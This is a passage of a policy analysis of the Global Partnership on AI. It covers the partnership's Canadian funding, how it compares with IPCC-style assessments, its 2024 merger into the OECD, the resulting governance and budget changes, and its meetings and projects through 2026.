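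Canada would be the obvious country to commission an independent evaluation, since it co-founded GPAI and paid for much of the Montréal centre. Ottawa committed C$10 million over five years as part of a C$15 million joint investment with Quebec, according to Research Money's *Business Scale-up and Productivity program*. Canada Economic Development for Quebec Regions' *Grants and Contributions* lists C$8.8 million for Montréal International, the agency that set up the centre, to help establish a new international AI organisation in the city between July 2020 and September 2025. This is probably most of the federal share.

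Canada's innovation ministry, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED), has not published an evaluation of GPAI or the centre. Neither appears in the list of evaluations on ISED's website, which goes back to 2005, or in the work completed in 2023–24 or the plans to 2029 that ISED (2024) set out. ISED's (2025) plan, which runs to 2030, includes the newer Canadian AI Safety Institute but not GPAI.

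Canadian law requires regular evaluations only for grant programmes that spend an average of C$5 million or more a year, and the centre received about C$2 million. Some of that money came through the Quebec regional agency, which ISED's evaluation plan does not cover. As a result, the main published measurements of GPAI's output come from an organisation whose funding depends on it.

ISED's *Evaluation of the Pan-Canadian Artificial Intelligence Strategy 2.0* reports that staff at CIFAR, a Canadian research institute that helps run the strategy, and others said international engagement had become essential, but that the strategy had not fully anticipated or funded it. CIFAR and its partners were paying for it out of their own budgets. The lack of planning and funding is a little surprising, because Canada had been promoting international cooperation on AI since 2018.

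### The assessment role that others took up

The projects were far from the scientific assessments that Canada and France had first wanted from IPAI, but GPAI kept the language of scientific assessment. Its members adopted the IPCC's climate-policy terms and its promise to assess evidence "on a comprehensive, objective, open, and transparent basis". They replaced human-induced climate change with the impacts of AI and kept most of the other wording.

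GPAI did not copy the IPCC's procedure for reviewing and approving reports. IPCC authors review the published research on a subject and put their drafts through several rounds of comment by experts and governments. Government delegates then approve the summary for policymakers line by line. The process is slow, but governments can't easily dismiss findings they have agreed to. GPAI's experts published reports under their own names, and their governments remained free to ignore them.

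GPAI carried out some small-scale assessments. The Future Society studied 84 pandemic tools, and the drug-discovery roadmap includes a survey of what AI could do in that field. The terms of reference also asked the experts for an annual report on "key AI developments and trends", but this was mainly a synthesis of the working groups' output. The experts worked only a few unpaid hours a month, so they could hardly have reviewed the whole field.

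Bengio has since led an assessment much closer to the original idea. After the Bletchley Park summit of November 2023, the British government asked him to chair what became the *International AI Safety Report*. About 100 experts contributed to the first full edition, published in January 2025, with an advisory panel nominated by 30 countries (including China), the United Nations, the European Union and the OECD. The report reviews the evidence on what general-purpose AI systems can do, what risks they pose and how well the available safeguards work, but it does not recommend policies. A second edition followed in February 2026. The report's scope is narrower than IPAI's would have been; it covers the future of work, for example, mainly as a risk. Governments also don't approve the text line by line. But it is a regular review of the science by a large international group, which GPAI never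 produced.

The United Nations has followed the IPCC model more closely. In August 2025 the General Assembly created an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, with 40 members who serve in a personal capacity. They are to publish an annual summary of policy-relevant evidence, without prescribing policy, and present it at a UN dialogue open to all governments.

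## The OECD secretariat and the integration of 2024

When the founders published the joint statement, they were still settling the terms on which the OECD would host GPAI's secretariat. Canada, France and the OECD then reached an agreement that was due to end in December 2023, and the members failed to agree on a replacement. They spent the first half of 2024 deciding what GPAI should become, and in July they merged it with the OECD's work on AI.

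### A host with a narrow job

The secretariat worked mainly for the governments. OECD (2020) announced that the secretariat would support the Council, where all member governments sat, and the Steering Committee, where some of them met the experts. Its staff planned meetings, wrote papers and minutes, ran elections for the governments' posts and kept the accounts under the 2022 terms of reference of the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI). They also handled administration across GPAI, "not including any technical or substantive aspects" of the experts' work. The experts had their own support staff at centres in Montréal, Paris and later Tokyo, which the host countries paid for.

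The OECD was a permanent observer in every GPAI body and could speak on any agenda item. It could also join each working group, partly so that the experts didn't duplicate the OECD's work. But every GPAI publication had to carry a disclaimer that GPAI was a separate entity and that the publication's views were not those of the OECD or its members.

The OECD expected that hosting GPAI's secretariat would bring it research to strengthen its policy analysis and help spread its standards. According to Brookings' *A new institution for governing AI?* (2024), Canada and France valued the legal and administrative convenience of the arrangement but wanted an independent institution under their own leadership, while the United States backed the OECD as host to keep GPAI close to the OECD's AI work. Andrew Wyckoff, who wrote the Brookings piece, used to run the OECD directorate responsible for that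 work, so his account is well informed but hardly neutral.

GPAI could duplicate much of the OECD's work on AI. The OECD had a Working Party on AI Governance for officials and a network of outside experts called ONE AI. By 2024 the network had six groups, including one on data and privacy and another on computing and climate, both close to subjects GPAI's experts were working on.

### The agreement runs out

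Talks on a new hosting agreement in 2023 "did not conclude successfully", according to a concept note by GPAI (2024), which gives no reason. The members extended the old arrangement by six months, to 30 June 2024. At their December 2023 summit, they also accepted the chair's proposal for a small working group on GPAI's future. Eighteen members joined at the start, and the group met five times between January and May.

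It came up with two options. GPAI could keep its structure and move the secretariat out of the OECD, or it could form a new joint body with the OECD under the GPAI name. Both departed from the joint statement, which described a separate partnership with a secretariat at the OECD.

On 7 March the officials on the Executive Council chose the joint body. They asked the working group to preserve GPAI's identity, include a wide range of countries, make the operation serve its members and leave room for experts and for different kinds of output. On 4 June they approved a detailed proposal, provided that it said more about the role of the centres. One member then asked for further clarification of equal treatment and control of the budget. The officials approved the final text on 26 June, when the hosting arrangement had four days left, and gave ministers until the 28th to object in writing, with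 silence counting as consent. The rules normally allowed two weeks, but the chair could shorten the period.

India, which chaired GPAI that year, announced the merger at a ministerial meeting in New Delhi on 3 July. The OECD (2024) said in its own announcement that the three centres would keep an active role.

### What the members disagreed about

The members did not publish which provisions each of them had wanted. The best evidence of this is the late additions to the text, which concern the centres, equal treatment and money. Canada, France and Japan had an interest in the centres because they were paying for them. Equal treatment and money mattered most to countries outside the OECD.

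India was one of those countries. At the 2023 summit in New Delhi, ministers had promised to strengthen GPAI's "unique and independent identity". The New Delhi declaration of July 2024 (GPAI, 2024) recalls that promise, which fits slightly awkwardly with the merger it announces three paragraphs later. India had helped to found GPAI and was chairing it, but had no vote in the OECD, which was about to absorb it. The declaration accordingly mentions several times the equality of members "irrespective of their OECD membership status".

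India may have been the member that asked for the June clarifications, but the other five members from outside the OECD were in the same position. It is also unclear whether India preferred a secretariat outside the OECD, which was the other option. The Indian government publicly claimed the result as a success. The Press Information Bureau's *6th meeting of the GPAI Ministerial Council* (2024) reported a consensus after "extensive discussions and deliberations" and presented it as proof of India's leadership on AI.

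The countries outside the OECD got a fairly strong promise of equal footing, which covers every discussion and decision of the partnership, including the admission of new members. The OECD was also arranging for their nationals to be eligible for jobs in the secretariat. But the partnership works under the OECD's rules of procedure, and although India can vote on the partnership's budget, that budget ultimately forms part of the OECD's overall budget, on which India has no vote.

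### Who decides

| | Before July 2024 | Since July 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Ministers | Council with final authority | Council that sets direction and endorses the Plenary's decisions |
| Officials | Executive Council, three meetings a year | Plenary, at least two meetings a year |
| Governments with experts | Steering Committee with six seats each and power to decide | Steering Group with no power to decide |
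| Usual decision rule | Two-thirds majority if a member objects | Consensus |
| Approval of expert reports | The experts leading the project | The Plenary, if the report is to carry the GPAI name |
| Secretariat | Administration only | Administration and the drafting of reports |

Under the old two-thirds rule, with all 29 members voting, a proposal needed 20 votes, so it took ten objectors to stop one. Now any one of the 47 members can do so. This protects smaller countries, which presumably helped India and the others to accept the merger, but it also lets any government keep an awkward subject off the agenda.

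The old Steering Committee needed eight of its twelve votes to make a decision. Governments therefore needed the votes of at least two experts, and five experts could block a work plan before it reached the Executive Council. The committee could also open a review of a member's conduct by simple majority, so in principle six experts and one government could have put another government under review. The members' 2024 concept note included no such procedure.

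The experts' co-chairs still sit on the new Steering Group, along with the three centres and representatives of business, trade unions, civil society and the technical community. They can propose projects there, and they attend the Plenary as observers who can speak but not vote. In 2024 the co-chairs could come from ten expert groups, four from GPAI and six from the OECD, so the experts may well have gained seats but lost all their votes.

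They have also lost control of the reports. The secretariat now drafts an outline with the relevant experts, takes it to the Steering Group and the Plenary for comment, and then writes the full document in consultation with the experts. The Plenary approves the document and "declassifies" it, the OECD's term for releasing it to the public. The published report carries both the GPAI and OECD logos, so the old disclaimer about separate entities would no longer make sense.

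On paper, the experts kept a good deal of freedom to work on their own. They and the centres can run projects outside the official programme under a related label, now usually "GPAI-associated". They must notify the members, who have three weeks to comment, and find funding outside the partnership's budget.

The merger also changed who counts as a GPAI expert. It combined the Multistakeholder Experts Group with ONE AI, and the OECD says the joint community has more than 500 people, compared with 100 to 150 in GPAI in 2021. The new community includes government officials. Members nominate the experts and the secretariat can invite others, but the rules no longer include self-nomination or the three-year term.

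### The money

Before the merger, each member's share of the secretariat's costs was EUR 54,000 a year. If all 29 members had paid in full, the total would have been about EUR 1.57 million a year. This calculated total is probably a maximum, because contributions were voluntary and members could grant exceptions.

Countries outside the OECD now pay EUR 20,000 a year, a cut of 63%. Six of them joined at the launch, and Malta and Saudi Arabia have joined since. At that rate, the eight countries' fees should total EUR 160,000 a year, excluding the European Union, or about a tenth of the old total. The OECD's members pay for most of the rest through its core budget.

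Countries such as Senegal save money, but it is less clear whether the 22 OECD countries that were already in GPAI do. They no longer pay the separate fee, which would have cost them about EUR 1.19 million in total, but they help fund the budget that replaced it, as do 16 OECD countries that had previously paid nothing towards GPAI. The members expected to save money by no longer running two overlapping secretariats, though the concept note includes no figure for what the OECD would spend on the merged one.

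The country that hosts a Council meeting still pays for it, and Canada, France and Japan still fund their own centres.

### The case for the merger

Saving money is only part of Wyckoff's argument in the Brookings piece. Because the centres organised all the substantive work, the other members saw GPAI as controlled by two countries and felt little ownership of it. Governments find it nearly impossible to give money to another government's centre. GPAI had also attracted members by suggesting that contributions would be small or voluntary, and its unstable budget led to frequent staff turnover. Wyckoff estimates that a new international body costs at least $5–7 million a year, guaranteed for five years. GPAI's secretariat fees were far below that, although the centres had money of their own.

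GPAI's purpose was also unclear. Many experts believed they would be recommending policy, while the United States and some large European countries insisted that their job was to supply practical tools. According to Wyckoff, the result was frustration and "a dearth of useful outputs". Meanwhile, the OECD's own experts produced a definition of AI, a scheme for classifying AI systems and a way of tracking incidents.

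Some of this is overstated. Britain and Singapore paid for projects through the Montréal centre, and the energy data platform is a useful output by most standards. But those two governments were exceptions, which tends to support the point about ownership. The diagnosis of the mission also fits what the American negotiators demanded in 2020. The merger eased that problem by placing the experts alongside a body that makes policy recommendations. The new Plenary can approve "guidance documents and frameworks", which is closer to policy than the 2022 rules allowed, though nothing it approves is binding.

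### The case against it

The main drawback of the integration is that it made the experts less independent. Today one government with a large pharmaceutical industry could keep a report like the drug-discovery roadmap from carrying the GPAI name. The experts could still publish it as an associated project, without the partnership's money or endorsement.

Government approval has an advantage, however, because a report that 47 members have accepted is harder to ignore. The IPCC's summaries benefit in the same way, but scientists write the IPCC's drafts, while the secretariat now writes GPAI's.

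The other worry is that developing countries will see GPAI as a branch of a rich countries' club. OECD members made up 22 of GPAI's 28 countries before the merger (79%) and 38 of 44 afterwards (86%). The OECD includes Colombia, Costa Rica, Mexico and Türkiye, so "rich" is a loose description. Wyckoff thought the merged body was diverse enough to escape the criticism. But Senegal is still its only African member, while China's new AI organisation had ten African countries among its first signatories, according to AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026).

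### Belgrade and the missing summit

The new Plenary first met on 12 and 13 November 2024, and ministers met in Belgrade on 4 December. The Belgrade declaration (GPAI, 2024) confirmed that the body's official name was GPAI, "to remove any ongoing uncertainty", which suggests that five months of references to an "integrated partnership" had confused people. The ministers promised analysis and good practice on many topics, including employment, intellectual property, biotechnology and sustainable agriculture.

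The meeting also showed how the need for consensus can block or delay a decision. Someone suggested mentioning UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of AI, which the smaller GPAI had reaffirmed in New Delhi that July. The members were "not fully aligned" (GPAI, 2025), so they left the reference out. One delegation needed more time for approval at home, so the ministers left Belgrade without formally adopting their declaration. The Serbian government's *Belgrade Ministerial Declaration on Artificial Intelligence adopted* later announced that all 44 countries and the European Union had consented.

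GPAI's members had agreed to meet next in Bratislava. In May 2025 Slovakia was planning a GPAI summit there for 25 and 26 November, with a ministerial Council and a "Bratislava Declaration", according to the Council of the EU's *AOB for the meeting of the Transport, Telecommunications and Energy Council* (2025). Slovakia held an AI forum on those dates, which Cedefop, the EU's agency for vocational training, describes as combining a high-level AI summit with two events on education. The latest entry in the OECD's *GPAI Declarations* is from Belgrade, so if GPAI's ministers met in Bratislava, they adopted no declaration. Neither Slovakia nor the OECD seems to have explained the change of plan.

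The Council met in New Delhi on 20 February 2026, alongside India's AI Impact Summit and more than 14 months after the Belgrade meeting. Singapore and South Korea chaired it and issued a summary, which fell short of the statement or declaration that members had envisaged in 2024 for each annual meeting. The members had, however, left themselves free to meet less often than once a year.

Officials have met more regularly. The Plenary met in Paris in June and November 2025 and again from 9 to 11 June 2026. In its *Report on the Tokyo Centre’s Participation in the GPAI Plenary Meeting* (2026), NICT, the Japanese research institute that runs the Tokyo centre, counts the June 2026 meeting as the fifth.

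### The work since the merger

In their February 2026 summary, the co-chairs of GPAI (2026) listed the main projects:

- a database of national AI policies, with new live data on computing capacity and investment;
- the system through which AI developers report on how they follow the Hiroshima code of conduct, a voluntary code that the G7 agreed in 2023;
- analysis of agentic AI, meaning systems that carry out tasks with some independence;
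- a catalogue of tools for making AI trustworthy;
- a policy toolkit for governments, including those outside GPAI;
- a study of AI in agriculture and other priority sectors.

Much of this looks like the OECD's work under a GPAI label. The OECD already had an online collection of AI policies when GPAI began, and it was assembling the catalogue of tools before the merger. The members partly wanted this when they set out to end duplication. As a result, though, the practical experiments the founders had in mind have mostly moved to the centres. NICT's *Report on Participation in the 2025 Autumn GPAI Plenary Meeting* (2025) describes associated projects the centres presented at the November 2025 Plenary, such as student communities and work on multilingual AI.

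Equal footing between OECD and non-OECD members has held up fairly well. Each year's pair of chairs has included one country from outside the OECD: India in 2024, Serbia in 2025 and Singapore in 2026. Agriculture is on the list of themes because India proposed it in 2023, according to the OECD's *Report on GPAI Sustainable Agriculture Convening* (2025), and it stayed there after India's term as chair ended.

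GPAI has also made some effort to reach countries that have not joined. In March 2026, officials and experts from Southeast Asia met in Bangkok to help develop the policy toolkit, with support from Japan and Britain, as NICT's *Report on Participation in the Second Co-creation Workshop* (2026) describes. In May, the experts' innovation workshop was held in Rio de Janeiro, its first time outside the centres' home cities, according to NICT's *Results of the Rio de Janeiro Innovation Workshop* (2026).

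The agentic AI project is the clearest example of the new division of labour. In June 2025 the secretariat and the Tokyo centre were preparing it together, according to NICT's *Report on the Tokyo Center’s Participation in the GPAI Plenary Meeting* (2025). That November the centre presented its plan to collect practical cases at a workshop of experts, who wanted a wider range of countries and subjects. In June 2026 the centre's secretary general, Yuko Harayama, reported to the Plenary on findings from interviews with companies and other organisations. The OECD's *Agentic AI in organisations* (2026), apparently based on those interviews, came out on 15 September. It examines how organisations in several regions build, use and govern agentic AI, and names only the OECD as its author.
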